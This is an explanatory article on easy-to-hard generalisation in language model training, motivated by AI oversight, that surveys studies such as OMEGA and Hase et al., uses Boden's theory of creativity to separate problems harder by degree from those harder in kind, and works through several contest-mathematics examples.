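# Easy-to-hard transfer when hard problems require new solution strategies

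## What easy-to-hard transfer means and why overseers rely on it

Easy-to-hard transfer, which most researchers call easy-to-hard generalisation, occurs when an AI model performs well on hard problems after training only on easier ones whose answers people could check. For example, a language model might train on high-school chemistry questions and then do well on college ones. This matters throughout machine learning because hard training problems are scarce and expensive. It also matters for AI safety because the people who train and supervise AI systems (their overseers) want correct work on problems whose answers they cannot check themselves.

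### The overseer's problem

Training needs some way to mark the model's work. People can mark easy problems reliably, but they become unreliable as problems get harder. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that on sufficiently specialised physics questions, people who hold or are studying for a doctorate can get as many as 40% wrong, even though the questions have objective answers. An answer key from such people would teach the model their mistakes, and unsolved problems have no answer key. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI gave a more distant example, in which an assistant writes a million lines of very complicated code and no reviewer could reliably tell whether it is safe to run.

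Overseers have two broad options when people can't reliably mark a task, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses both for AI systems that do safety research. One is scalable oversight, which tries to improve the marking, for example by breaking a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make. The other is to train on tasks that people can mark and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. An overseer might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will then be good at designing new experiments that reveal whether a model is honest.

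On the second route, an overseer who cannot judge the hard task also cannot measure whether the skill carried over to it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the overseer must therefore either understand transfer well enough to predict it or find a better way of judging the hard task. To study the first option, experimenters simulate the overseer's position using hard problems whose answers they know. They keep those answers out of the training and use them for the test. Burns and colleagues had described this set-up in 2023, with an "easy" set that has reliable labels and a "hard" set that has none.

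### The basic terms

A problem from a well-known collection of contest mathematics will illustrate most of the vocabulary. Tom owns six marbles: one red, one green, one blue, and three yellow ones that look exactly alike. If he picks out two, how many different groups could he end up with? He can take two yellows, which gives one group, or two different colours, which gives six, so the answer is 7.

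The *base model* is the model before the training stage under discussion. For example, if someone is about to train an instruction-following chatbot on marble problems, that chatbot is the base model. Burns and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a model that has had only pretraining, the first long stage of learning to predict text.

*Supervised fine-tuning* is further training in which the model imitates worked solutions. Training on the marble question together with the two-case argument above makes the model more likely to write that argument.

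In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* the model tries the problem itself and earns a reward when a program confirms the result. It may write any reasoning it likes about the marbles, and if the last line is 7, the reward is 1. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for training language models, where this stage comes last, after supervised fine-tuning. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the objective in its simplest form:

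J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

Here x is a problem drawn from the training set, y is a response from the model with parameters θ, and r is the reward for the final result. Training adjusts θ to maximize the average reward. Since r depends only on the final result, two different strategies that both reach 7 earn the same reward. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from particular solutions, so the strategy matters as well as the result.

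An *automatic verifier* is a program that scores or checks a candidate solution by fixed rules. Examples include the comparison with 7 and unit tests, which run a piece of code on inputs for which the programmer knows the right output. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote 164 programming problems, with an average of 7.7 unit tests each, for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Both kinds of check require someone to know the right answers beforehand.

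An *evaluator* is a trained model or a person that judges solutions without a fixed procedure that guarantees a correct verdict. For example, a model might read the marble solution line by line and estimate whether each step is sound. An evaluator needs no answer key, so an overseer can use one on a problem nobody has solved, but it can be wrong.

Finally, *pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The model that Chen and colleagues tested, Codex, solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. To estimate the figure for a single problem they drew n = 200 attempts, counted the c that passed, and calculated the chance that a random k of the 200 would include at least one success:

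pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. One of their problems asked for a function to decode a scrambled string, and a single attempt by Codex had a chance of about 0.005 of passing. That is one success in 200, which makes pass@1 half a percent and pass@100 fifty percent. A model can thus have a solution within reach that a single try would almost never bring out, and anyone who wants to know whether training taught a new strategy has to rule out that it only made a rare one common.

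### The findings that made the idea attractive

Hase and colleagues asked how much an overseer loses by having only easy training problems. Their four question sets covered school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general-knowledge trivia, and arithmetic word problems. They measured difficulty in seven ways, six of them human measures: grade level, an expert's rating, the type of cognitive skill a question calls for, question length, answer length, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh was based on how badly smaller models did on the question. The main model was Llama-2-70b, a base model from Meta. The "training" was light, consisting of either about eight to ten solved examples in the prompt or fine-tuning on 160 examples.

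Their yardstick was the Supervision Gap Recovered:

(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are scores on hard test questions, measured after training on easy examples, after no training, and after training on hard examples. A value of 1 means that easy examples worked as well as hard ones, and 0 means that they worked no better than no training. Most values fell between 0.7 and 1. Training on high-school examples and testing on college questions gave 0.97.

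That number is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 1.56. It is based on 603 college questions, and there was probably not much of a gap to recover. (Across the high-school and college questions together, ten examples of mixed difficulty raised the score from 48% to 57%.) The result for school science is more certain: examples from grades 3 to 5 recovered 0.96 of the gap on grade 8 questions, give or take 0.10. The effect also weakened as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the questions grew. On the college questions, grade 8 examples recovered 74% of the gap and grade 3 examples recovered 57%.

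When hard examples cost twice as much to label as easy ones, spending a fixed budget on easy examples more often than not led to better scores on hard test examples than spending it on hard ones. The same was true in a test where 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong.

Hase and colleagues acknowledge the limits of what ten examples in a prompt can do. They think the easy examples draw out knowledge the model already had from pretraining, and they do not conclude that it learned new skills. If they are right, the result is good news for overseers whose model already knows how to solve the hard problems, but it is little evidence about models that don't. Scoring the test also required a trustworthy human label for every question, so the study could not include unsolved scientific questions, the case overseers worry about most.

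Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, studied the question in contest mathematics, using MATH, the dataset that the marble problem comes from. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected its 12,500 problems from American competitions and gave each a level from 1 to 5. The levels follow ratings from AoPS (Art of Problem Solving, a community for contest mathematics) and reflect how hard people find a problem within its subject. The first few questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, while problems from the AIME, a much harder invitational exam, are level 5.

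Sun and colleagues treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and provided worked solutions and answers for those problems. They treated levels 4 and 5 as hard and provided only the questions. The five levels occur in a ratio of roughly 1:2:2:3:3, so the two halves are close in size. The split mimics mathematics as a whole, which has many problems with known solutions and some famous ones without. The test set had 500 problems from all five levels. Later researchers have often reused the split, partly because the study found that evaluators trained on the easy half could help pick out correct solutions in the hard half.

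### The correction

Both studies relied on human ideas of difficulty. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspected that this was part of the trouble with a literature whose findings disagreed, and they rated difficulty from the behaviour of models instead. A public leaderboard had stored the answers of thousands of language models to six sets of test questions, between 4,354 and 5,870 models per set. To turn these answers into ratings they used item response theory, which testing agencies use for exams such as the SAT. In its simplest form each question has a difficulty β, each test-taker has an ability θ, and

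P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model whose ability (θ) equals a question's difficulty (β) has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%. A statistical fit finds the values of θ and β that best explain which models answered which questions correctly. Refitting with a random quarter of the models hardly changed the ranking of questions by difficulty.

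They sorted each question set into ten equal bins from easiest to hardest. For each of seven instruction-following models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, they fine-tuned a separate copy on each bin, tested that copy on the other nine, and compared its results with those of the model before fine-tuning.

Gains were largest near the training difficulty and shrank with distance from it, sometimes until the fine-tuned model did worse than it had before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of expert-level questions, training on the easiest bin helped on neighbouring bins, but the gains faded quickly from about the middle of the difficulty scale. Transfer was better on arithmetic word problems, where it was moderate in the Qwen models, though the Llama models showed none for most bins. Transfer from hard to easy was also inconsistent. Kordi and colleagues published the study in a conference volume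 in March 2026.

Human and model difficulty were only weakly related. The strongest rank correlations were 0.56 for answer length in MATH and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in the word problems. The number of steps in MATH had almost no correlation with model difficulty (−0.08). One question in the hardest bin for models comes from third-grade science and asks what happens when a force pushes a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving. Grouping questions by grade level would have classed it as easy.

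The new study overturns less of the earlier result than it first appears to. The Supervision Gap Recovered compares easy training with hard training, so it is near 1 whenever the two help equally, even if both help only a little. Hase and colleagues could therefore find values close to 1 on the school science questions while Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from training on any bin. The new study also used only level 5 problems from MATH, so all ten of its bins fall within what Sun and colleagues called hard, and it does not retest their split between easy and hard problems.

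It also used only supervised fine-tuning, and the training method seems to matter. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained video models to solve mazes using only easy examples. On ordinary mazes, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 97.0% on easy ones and 57.2% on hard ones, while the supervised model scored 40.1% and 6.0%. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for language models on planning and related tasks, where every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning gave some improvement on hard cases after training on easy ones.

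The evidence from reinforcement learning is inconclusive, however. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had an AI model sort MATH problems into five difficulty levels, then trained models on one level at a time. After training on level 1, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 52% on level 5 problems, the same as before training, and a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 43.5% to 41%. On a second, balanced test, the smaller model rose from 22.5% to 32.5% after training on level 1, and to 47.5% after training on level 5. But for that test they selected the saved version of each model that scored best on the test itself, which inflates the gain.

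Each of these studies ranks problems on a single scale, based on school grade, number of reasoning steps or how often five thousand other models failed. But problems with the same difficulty score can require different methods. A larger maze may be solvable by the same exploration as a small one, in which case solving it shows that a familiar method works on larger problems. Another problem with the same score may require the solver to drop that method and find a different one. If the hard problems in these tests were mostly like the larger maze, even perfect transfer would leave open what happens on problems that require a new method.

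## Harder by degree and harder in kind

A *solution strategy* is the plan that organises a solution, as opposed to the steps that carry it out. The marble problem has at least two. One is the earlier split into cases, two yellows or two different colours. Another is to count the groups Tom could choose if he had plenty of every colour, then subtract the ones he can't make. That gives ten groups, minus three (two reds, two greens, two blues) that need marbles he doesn't have. Both strategies reach 7, but they share almost no steps.

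If Tom also owned one marble in each of thirty-six more colours, the first plan would still work. He could take two yellows or any of 780 pairs of different colours, so the answer would be 781. The new problem is *harder by degree*, meaning the strategy already learned still solves it, but with more steps, larger numbers or more cases. A problem is *harder in kind* when the strategies already learned cannot practically solve it, so the solver needs a different one.

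### Boden's three forms of creativity

Much of the vocabulary for this distinction comes from Margaret Boden, who worked on creativity and computing at the University of Sussex. She described three ways of arriving at a new idea in *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998) and again in *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004), an extract from her book *The Creative Mind*.

*Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. *Exploratory* creativity works within what Boden calls a conceptual space, a structured style of thinking such as a school of painting or a branch of theoretical chemistry. The explorer finds something that the style always allowed but nobody had noticed. *Transformational* creativity changes the style itself by altering, dropping or adding one of its defining dimensions, which makes previously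 impossible ideas possible.

She admits that the line between tweaking a style and transforming it is partly a matter of judgement, though it gets clearer as the style becomes better defined. One of her examples, a formal grammar that generates Frank Lloyd Wright's Prairie houses and new houses in the same style, suggests a way to draw the line. In that grammar, a balcony is a superficial choice because no other decision depends on it, while many later decisions depend on the fireplace. Checking whether later decisions depend on a choice works for solutions too. In the marble problem, it makes no difference which case Tom counts first, but the decision to subtract determines what he has to count, so it belongs to the strategy.

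Boden also separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve is creative in the first sense, even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. Easy-to-hard transfer mostly concerns the first kind of novelty. A trick from an old algebra book is still a new strategy for a model that never learned it.

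### The three axes of OMEGA

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu et al., 2025) turns Boden's typology into a mathematics benchmark. Forty templates generate problems in six areas, from arithmetic to logic puzzles, and a program computes the answers. Each template is meant to require a single strategy and has a measure of complexity, such as the number of rows in a matrix. The benchmark pairs training problems with test problems in three ways, called axes of generalisation.

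*Exploratory generalisation* means extending one known strategy to more complex problems. The model trains on problems from one template up to a cutoff in complexity and is tested on problems above it. For example, it trains on counting the rectangles whose sides lie along the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon, and is tested on counting them for a twelve-sided figure.

*Compositional generalisation* means combining several known strategies in a new way. For example, one training problem is to find the greatest common divisor of 21385 and 2961, and another is to find the roots of a cubic. The test problem is to find the greatest common divisor of the polynomials x^5 + x^3 − x^2 − 1 and x^4 − 3x^2 − 4. A solver can factorise them, as when finding roots, into (x^2 + 1)(x^3 − 1) and (x^2 + 1)(x^2 − 4), and then take the common factor, x^2 + 1, as with whole numbers.

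*Transformative generalisation* means switching to a strategy not shown in training. Sun, Hu and colleagues keep the subject the same but choose test problems on which the familiar tactic "either fails or becomes intractably cumbersome". These problems are the most clearly harder in kind.

OMEGA's categories match Boden's only loosely. Boden's explorers can find surprising things within a style, whereas OMEGA's exploratory tests require the same procedure on a bigger problem. OMEGA's transformative tests stay within ordinary mathematics, but a transformation in Boden's sense changes the rules of a style. By her standard, a clever substitution in algebra is probably exploration. *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition* (Aenugu, 2026) includes a historical case that is closer to a transformation. Mathematicians tried for a long time to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms,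 but eventually replaced it with alternatives and studied the resulting geometries.

### Insight as a change of representation

Psychologists have studied the same distinction using puzzles. In one, a landscape gardener must plant four trees so that each is the same distance from each of the others. No arrangement on flat ground works. The solution is to plant three trees at the corners of an equilateral triangle and the fourth on a mound in the middle that is high enough to make all the distances equal.

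Stellan Ohlsson and other psychologists explain such solutions by a change in how the solver represents the problem. In the 1999 version by Ohlsson, Günther Knoblich and others, which Aenugu builds on, reaching an impasse can trigger a new representation. The solver can then find a solution that was inaccessible under the old one. The gardener's new representation no longer treats the garden as flat.

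In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) looked for signs of this in how close solvers felt to a solution. In their second experiment, university students tried school algebra problems and insight puzzles, including the four trees, with four minutes for each. Every 15 seconds they marked how close they felt on a line from "cold" to "hot". On algebra, the marks moved gradually towards hot in the minute before a correct answer, but on the insight puzzles they hardly moved until the answer came.

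Gradual warming fits a search method that Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had described, in which the solver compares the current state with the goal and picks a move that reduces the difference. This comparison may not guide a solver who needs a new representation, because moves within the old one don't bring the solver closer to the answer.

The students were also poor judges of their own chances. Before starting, they ranked the problems by how likely they were to solve them. The rank correlation with actual success was 0.40 for algebra but only 0.08 for insight puzzles, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The group's solve rate on each problem predicted success much better, with correlations of 0.60 for algebra and 0.77 for insight. A difficulty score based on other solvers, like the one Kordi and colleagues computed from thousands of models, might therefore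 predict success on an insight problem quite well without indicating that the problem needs an insight.

One weakness in the evidence, which Metcalfe and Wiebe acknowledge, is that they chose their insight problems largely by reputation and had no well-defined criterion for what counted as one. They proposed using the warmth ratings as the criterion, so that a problem counts as an insight problem for a person if that person's ratings stay flat and then jump.

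### Two problems worked through

Two of OMEGA's transformative pairs show what a change of strategy involves. The first is about counting words, where a word is any string of letters. The training problem asks how many different words of length 5 one can make from three c's, two a's and two t's. The familiar tactic is to split into cases by the number of c's:

- With three c's, the other two letters are aa, at or tt. These can be arranged in 10, 20 and 10 ways, which makes 40.
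- With two c's, the other three are aat or att, with 30 arrangements each, which makes 60.
- With one c, the other four must be aatt, which makes 30.

There aren't enough a's and t's to do without c altogether, so the answer is 130.

The test problem asks for the number of words of length n that can be made from the letters a, b and c when each letter can be used at most n − 1 times. For n = 5, the same tactic requires listing 18 combinations of letters and counting the arrangements of each. The number of combinations is (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 − 3, which is 63 for n = 10 and 5,148 for n = 100. Because n is not fixed, no finite list of combinations can answer the question.

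The other strategy begins by ignoring the limit on letters. Each of the n positions can then hold any of three letters, so there are 3^n words. A word breaks the limit only if it uses some letter n times, which means that it consists of that letter alone. There are three such words, so the answer is

3^n − 3

For n = 5 that is 243 − 3 = 240.

The second pair is about solving equations. In the training problem, −36x^3 + 272x^2 − 412x − 240 = 0, the familiar tactic is the rational root test. If a polynomial with whole-number coefficients has a fraction in lowest terms as a root, the numerator divides the last coefficient and the denominator divides the first. After cancelling a common factor of −4, this leaves 48 candidates, and trying them gives the roots 5, 3 and −4/9.

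The test problem is

x^5 + 10x^3 + 20x − 4 = 0

Here the test allows only 1, 2, 4 and their negatives, and none of them works. The left side is −4 at x = 0 and 27 at x = 1, so there is a root between 0 and 1, but it isn't a fraction. The solver can't look up a formula either, because equations of degree five have no general solution in radicals. Any exact solution has to use some special feature of this equation.

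The new strategy is to substitute x = t − 2/t. Expanding the powers gives:

x^5 = t^5 − 10t^3 + 40t − 80/t + 80/t^3 − 32/t^5

10x^3 = 10t^3 − 60t + 120/t − 80/t^3

20x = 20t − 40/t

When these are added, everything cancels except the first and last terms of x^5. The equation becomes t^5 − 32/t^5 = 4. Multiplying through by t^5 and writing s for t^5 gives an ordinary quadratic:

s^2 − 4s − 32 = 0

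Its roots are 8 and −4. (The hint that Sun, Hu and colleagues print with the problem describes a quadratic in t^2, but the calculation gives one in t^5.) Taking s = 8 gives t = 8^(1/5), and therefore

x = 8^(1/5) − 4^(1/5) ≈ 0.196

The other root, s = −4, gives the same x. There are no other real solutions, because the left side of the original equation always increases with x.

Both problems take only elementary steps once the solver has the plan. The hard part is thinking to count words that cannot exist, or to replace one unknown with a more complicated expression, because both moves seem at first to make the problem worse.

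### How firm the distinction is

Whether a problem is harder in kind depends on what the solver already knows. The substitution above is one case of a general identity. If x = t − a/t, then

x^5 + 5ax^3 + 5a^2x = t^5 − a^5/t^5

A student who has practised this will see the coefficients 10 and 20, recognise a = 2, and treat the problem as an exercise. OMEGA contains a clear example of the same effect. One of its transformative tests asks for the rank of a matrix with a chessboard pattern of ones and zeros. The rank is the smallest number of rows that can be combined to produce all the others. The intended insight is that the pattern is a sum of two very simple matrices, so the rank is 2 at any size above one. The base model scored 70% on this test before OMEGA's training began, so what the test required was not very new to it.

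OMEGA classifies one problem in two ways. The question about rectangles in a twelve-sided figure is an exploratory test for a model trained on rectangles in an octagon, and a compositional test for a model trained separately on rotating polygons and on finding patterns in strings of letters. Whether a problem is novel therefore depends on the solver's history. For a language model, that history includes pretraining on a huge body of text, so an experimenter who controls only the last thousand training problems may be wrong about which strategies are new to the model.

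The answer also depends on how finely one describes a strategy. A solver who sticks to splitting into cases can still answer the word problem for every n by sorting words only by the number of c's and leaving the other positions free. For n = 5, the cases from no c's to four c's contain 30, 80, 80, 40 and 10 words, or 240 in total. For general n, the binomial theorem simplifies the sum to 3^n − 3. One could call this the old strategy done well or a new strategy built from the old one and a theorem, and I see no fact about the solution that determines which description is right.

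Wiggins (2006) points out in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* that Boden's theory leaves it unclear where exploring a conceptual space ends and transforming it begins. In his formal version, one set of rules determines which of all possible ideas belong to the space, a second determines how a particular thinker moves around in it, and a third assigns value to what the thinker finds. If the space contained every possible idea, a thinker could reach any idea by exploration and would never need a transformation. Some ideas may also lie inside the space but be out of reach for a thinker with poor search rules.

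Both worked solutions fit that last description. They obey the ordinary rules of mathematics, but a solver of the training problems lacks the habit of trying such moves. When people ask whether a model can find a new strategy, they usually mean a change in its search rules. That is less than Boden's transformation requires, but it may be just as hard to achieve.

Finally, whether a problem requires an insight depends partly on whether the solver can use brute force. A computer can list all 243 strings of length 5 and discard three of them instantly. It can find the root of the quintic to three decimal places by halving the interval from 0 to 1 about ten times, so that problem requires an insight only if the answer must be exact. Some of OMEGA's transformative problems are easy to solve with the familiar method. One is to integrate a product of two polynomials. The first adds up the powers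 of x from 1 to x^4, and the second is the same except that its odd powers have minus signs. The insight is that the odd powers cancel in the product, but multiplying out and integrating term by term, the tactic from training, takes only 25 small products. Another is to count the paths across a ten-by-ten grid with a wall in it. Noticing the wall gives the answer, 10, at once, and so does a table of 100 entries, each the sum of two neighbours.

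Aenugu gives a way of thinking about such cases. A problem can be solvable in principle with the solver's present tools and still cost too much to solve. Looking for a new representation is worthwhile when

expected cost of finding it + cost of solving with it < expected cost of carrying on without it

On this view, the boundary between degree and kind moves as more computation becomes practical, and fewer problems are harder in kind for a model that can run code than for one that must write out every step. But a question about every n has infinitely many cases, and no machine can check them all.

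### The pessimistic argument

With these qualifications, one can state the case against relying on easy-to-hard transfer as an argument with three premises:

- P1. The hard problems that matter need strategies that are absent from the training problems.
- P2. Training strengthens only strategies that the model already produces.
- P3. Evaluators trained on familiar strategies cannot judge unfamiliar ones.

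Therefore, easy-to-hard transfer fails where overseers need it most.

P1 and P2 are meant to show that the trained model will not use the strategy it needs. Under P3, even if the model happened on the right strategy, the evaluator would not recognise its worth.

There is a gap between P1 and P2. A model may already produce a strategy that is absent from the training problems, because it may have learned it in pretraining. Suppose a model saw the substitution x = t − a/t in pretraining but rarely uses it. Training on other algebra problems might make it more likely to try substitutions in general, and it could then solve the quintic even though both premises are true. Hase and colleagues thought easy examples worked in much this way, by drawing out knowledge the model already had. To close the gap, the pessimist must add that the base model does not produce the needed strategies either, which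 is a much stronger claim.

The history of mathematics makes P1 appealing. After finding formulas for equations of degree two, three and four, mathematicians repeatedly failed to find one for degree five. They made progress when they stopped looking for the roots and studied the ways of permuting them, which helped give rise to group theory. The first objection is that such episodes are rare. By Aenugu's own account, mathematicians between these episodes mostly make progress by combining the tools they have. Boden thinks most professional scientists make a justly respected living from exploration, and Wiggins adds that a discovery that is very hard to find inside an existing space can matter more than many transformations. The same may be true of the work that overseers want from AI. For example, a million lines of code might be hard to review mainly because of the volume.

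The reasoning behind P2 is that a reward can reinforce only what the model has tried, so if no attempt uses the right strategy, training can't reinforce it. Nouha Dziri, one of OMEGA's creators, takes roughly this view in a blog post also titled *OMEGA* (Dziri, 2025). She concludes that reinforcement learning mainly reinforces patterns that the model has already seen or absorbed in pretraining. Her main evidence is the benchmark's transformative tests, on which training helped little.

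One can object that repeatedly strengthening what already exists may lead a long way. If a model uses a strategy once in 200 attempts, making that strategy common changes what the model is likely to try next. Boden describes evolutionary programs that make random changes to their own rules, keep the best results and breed the next generation from them. The sculptor William Latham used such a program to produce three-dimensional forms of a type he could not have imagined himself. Each round of selection chose only among forms the program had already generated, yet the final forms were not present in the first generation. Whether language model training can build up changes in this way is an empirical question.

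Boden's argument that ideas from a transformed space need at least partly different kinds of evaluation from ideas in the old space also supports P3. Her example of faulty evaluation is AM, an early program that invented mathematical concepts, whose built-in rules for what was interesting were often mistaken by human standards. An evaluator trained on case-by-case solutions might similarly mark down a solution to the word problem that starts by counting words nobody can make.

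Some tests of a solution do not depend on the strategy that produced it. Anyone can put 0.196 back into the quintic and see that the left side comes out close to zero, whether the number came from a substitution, repeated halving or a guess. As Boden notes, people in well-regulated domains can often state the criteria clearly enough for a program to apply them, and one early evolutionary program located leaks in oil pipelines on that basis. An automatic verifier needs no experience of the new strategy, but someone has to write down the criteria it applies. This is easy for the root of an equation and much harder for whether a million lines of code are safe to run.

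## Controlled tests: training on one strategy and testing on another

To test whether a model can transfer anything from one strategy to another, experimenters need to know which strategy the training taught. This is hard with ordinary problem collections because they mix dozens of methods, and a higher score does not show which of them improved. OMEGA avoids this problem by using templates that each have one intended strategy.

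### How OMEGA isolates a strategy

Each template has complexity levels from 1 to 5. Matrices grow from three rows to nine, and the numbers in greatest-common-divisor problems grow from about four digits to thirty. In logic-grid puzzles, where clues about neighbours and birthdays determine who lives in which house, the number of people or attributes rises from two to six.

Sun, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 training problems per setting, all from levels 1 and 2. For the exploratory tests, they used 100 level 3 problems from the same template. For the compositional tests, they split the training set evenly between two templates. The transformative tests are designed so that the practised tactic fails. Every setting also has a control test with new problems like those in training. If a model fails the control test, it never learned the familiar strategy, so little can be concluded from its failure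 on the other test.

The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters. It learned through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem (64 here), and training makes attempts with above-average rewards for the group more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt earns the same reward, so the training problems had to be ones that the base model sometimes solved.

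### Results on the three axes

The best result was on logic-grid puzzles, where training raised accuracy from 30% to 91% at the familiar levels and to 83% on the harder puzzles, gains of 61 and 53 points. In geometry, where the model started below 15%, it gained 31 points on familiar problems and 8 on harder ones. On greatest common divisors, accuracy rose from 6% to 10% at level 3 but stayed at 3% at level 5, even when the training went up to level 4. The main exploratory test is only one level above the training, so it shows that the model can extend a strategy a little, but not how far.

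Training helped less when problems required combining strategies. It raised accuracy on polygon rotation from 13% to 69%, but the gain on problems that needed two practised skills together was typically under 6 points. Two pairs of skills had larger gains: practice in matrix rank and in the probabilities of shuffled letters raised accuracy on their combination from 30% to 38%, and practice in polygon rotation and letter patterns raised it on theirs from 5% to 20%. When Sun, Hu and colleagues trained on two unrelated skills instead (linear equations and greatest common divisors), the scores fell to 12% and 2%. This suggests that the two gains came from practising the relevant skills and not from practice in general.

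The average may be weak because the training contained no combinations. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to carry out unseen chains of four operations. Reinforcement learning on single operations added 10 points, while the same amount of training on chains of three added 38. A model may need some practice at combining operations before it can handle new combinations.

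Some of OMEGA's combined problems also require little of the skills they are meant to combine. In one, the centre of a circle of radius 4 moves along the curve (t, t²), starting at t = 0, and the solver must find when the circle first becomes tangent to the x-axis. This happens when the centre is at height 4, so t = 2. The solver needs almost nothing from the training problems, which involved long geometric constructions and counting the points where two graphs cross.

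The base model mostly scored below 20% on the transformative tests, and it still scored low after training, often 0%. The control tests show that it had learned the familiar tactics. For instance, its accuracy on ordinary matrix-rank problems rose by 56 points. Sun, Hu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone may not be enough for models to discover new ways of reasoning, and that models may need to see varied strategies earlier, in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning.

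### The chessboard matrix and the stacked circles

Two of the seven transformative settings did not follow the pattern. On the chessboard matrix, the base model scored 70%, and training lowered its score by 30 points. The training matrices had three or four rows, and the familiar tactic was Gaussian elimination, which means subtracting multiples of rows from one another and counting the nonzero rows that remain. Sun, Hu and colleagues infer that training reinforced a brittle habit and displaced a better approach the model already had.

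The fall is a warning that narrow training can harm performance on closely related problems. But the explanation has a problem, because a model that had mastered elimination should have improved. Elimination works very well on a chessboard matrix, where all the odd rows are identical and so are all the even rows. Subtracting the first row from every other odd row and the second from every other even row leaves only two nonzero rows, whatever the size of the matrix.

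The form of the question may have caused the trouble. The training problems listed the numbers in each matrix, whereas the published test problem defines an n-by-n matrix by a rule: an entry is 1 if its row and column numbers have an even sum, and 0 otherwise. The model may have learned to process lists of numbers and become worse at reasoning about a rule. Transcripts of its attempts could show whether this happened.

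The other exception was a geometry setting, where the score rose by 10 points. In the published example, a circle has radius 1. A second circle has its centre at the top of the first and passes through the ends of the first circle's horizontal diameter. A third stands in the same relation to the second, and so on. How far is the top of the fifth circle from the centre of the first? The intended insight is that the radii form a geometric sequence, each √2 times the last, so that nobody needs to construct the circles. But five circles are not many. Their radii are 1, √2, 2, 2√2 and 4, and the distance is the sum:

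1 + √2 + 2 + 2√2 + 4 = 7 + 3√2 ≈ 11.24

Sun, Hu and colleagues read the model's solutions and found that it still used the naive method and succeeded only on simple variants.

The familiar method also solves the integration and grid problems described earlier, so a careful solver could finish four of the seven published examples without the intended insight. Low scores on such problems are weak evidence that the model lacked a new strategy, since it might equally have failed to carry out the old one. Failure on the quintic equation is better evidence, because the rational root test cannot find its root.

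A later paper, *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), suggests that few of the test problems could show a difference between kinds of training in models of this size. In a sample of 100 transformative problems, a 7-billion-parameter base model had already solved 42, and no model of that size solved another 34. That leaves about 24 informative problems.

The original tests were smaller still, with 20 to 50 problems per setting, so a 10-point change is two to five problems and the 30-point fall is six to fifteen. Sun, Hu and colleagues give no error bars, because each training run took about twelve hours on 32 high-end processors. If the matrix problems differed mainly in size, nearly all had the same answer, 2, and a change in one of the model's habits could have changed its results on many of them at once.

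### The same procedure in another form

A model that has learned the right procedure may still fail when the form of the problem changes. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* demonstrates this with planning problems. Each problem describes a task, such as making a salad, with steps of known length. Some steps must wait for others, while some can run in parallel. The model must find the shortest time needed to finish the task, which is the total length of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. The problems were written in ordinary English, as a graph in the form of a list of connections, or as Python code, and the same procedure solves all three versions.

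Training on one form gave good results on that form but did not reliably help with the others. After training on graphs alone, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters did not recognise the same structure in English and instead added up the times of all the steps.

Practice with graphs still helped when the model also practised in English. The model solved 78.2% of the English problems after training on graphs and then English, compared with 69.8% after the same number of training steps on English alone, a difference of 19 problems out of 225. Reversing the order lowered the score to 43.1%. Starting with code instead of graphs gave 38.2%, apparently because the model learned little from the code.

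OMEGA's models had no such second stage. In cases like the chessboard matrix, the test changed both the intended strategy and how the problem was stated, so either change could have caused a failure.

*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes another way to achieve transfer. A harness is software around a language model, and this one lets the model hand parts of a task to fresh model calls. A model trained inside the harness learned a high-level plan in one domain and used it in other domains with a similar structure, while the separate calls handled the details of each domain. A model trained without the harness transferred poorly, although its training scores had risen by a similar amount.

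### Bouncing balls

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on OMEGA, applied its three axes to programming. One part of their DELTA benchmark uses invented factory puzzles to test whether reinforcement learning can find a strategy that the base model never uses. The part that tests transfer uses problems about bouncing balls.

The model has to write a program that simulates objects bouncing inside polygonal boxes and returns an object's position at a given time. A physics engine supplies the correct positions, and a program earns the reward only if it passes every test. Even GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, solved only about 30% of the simplest problems with several boxes.

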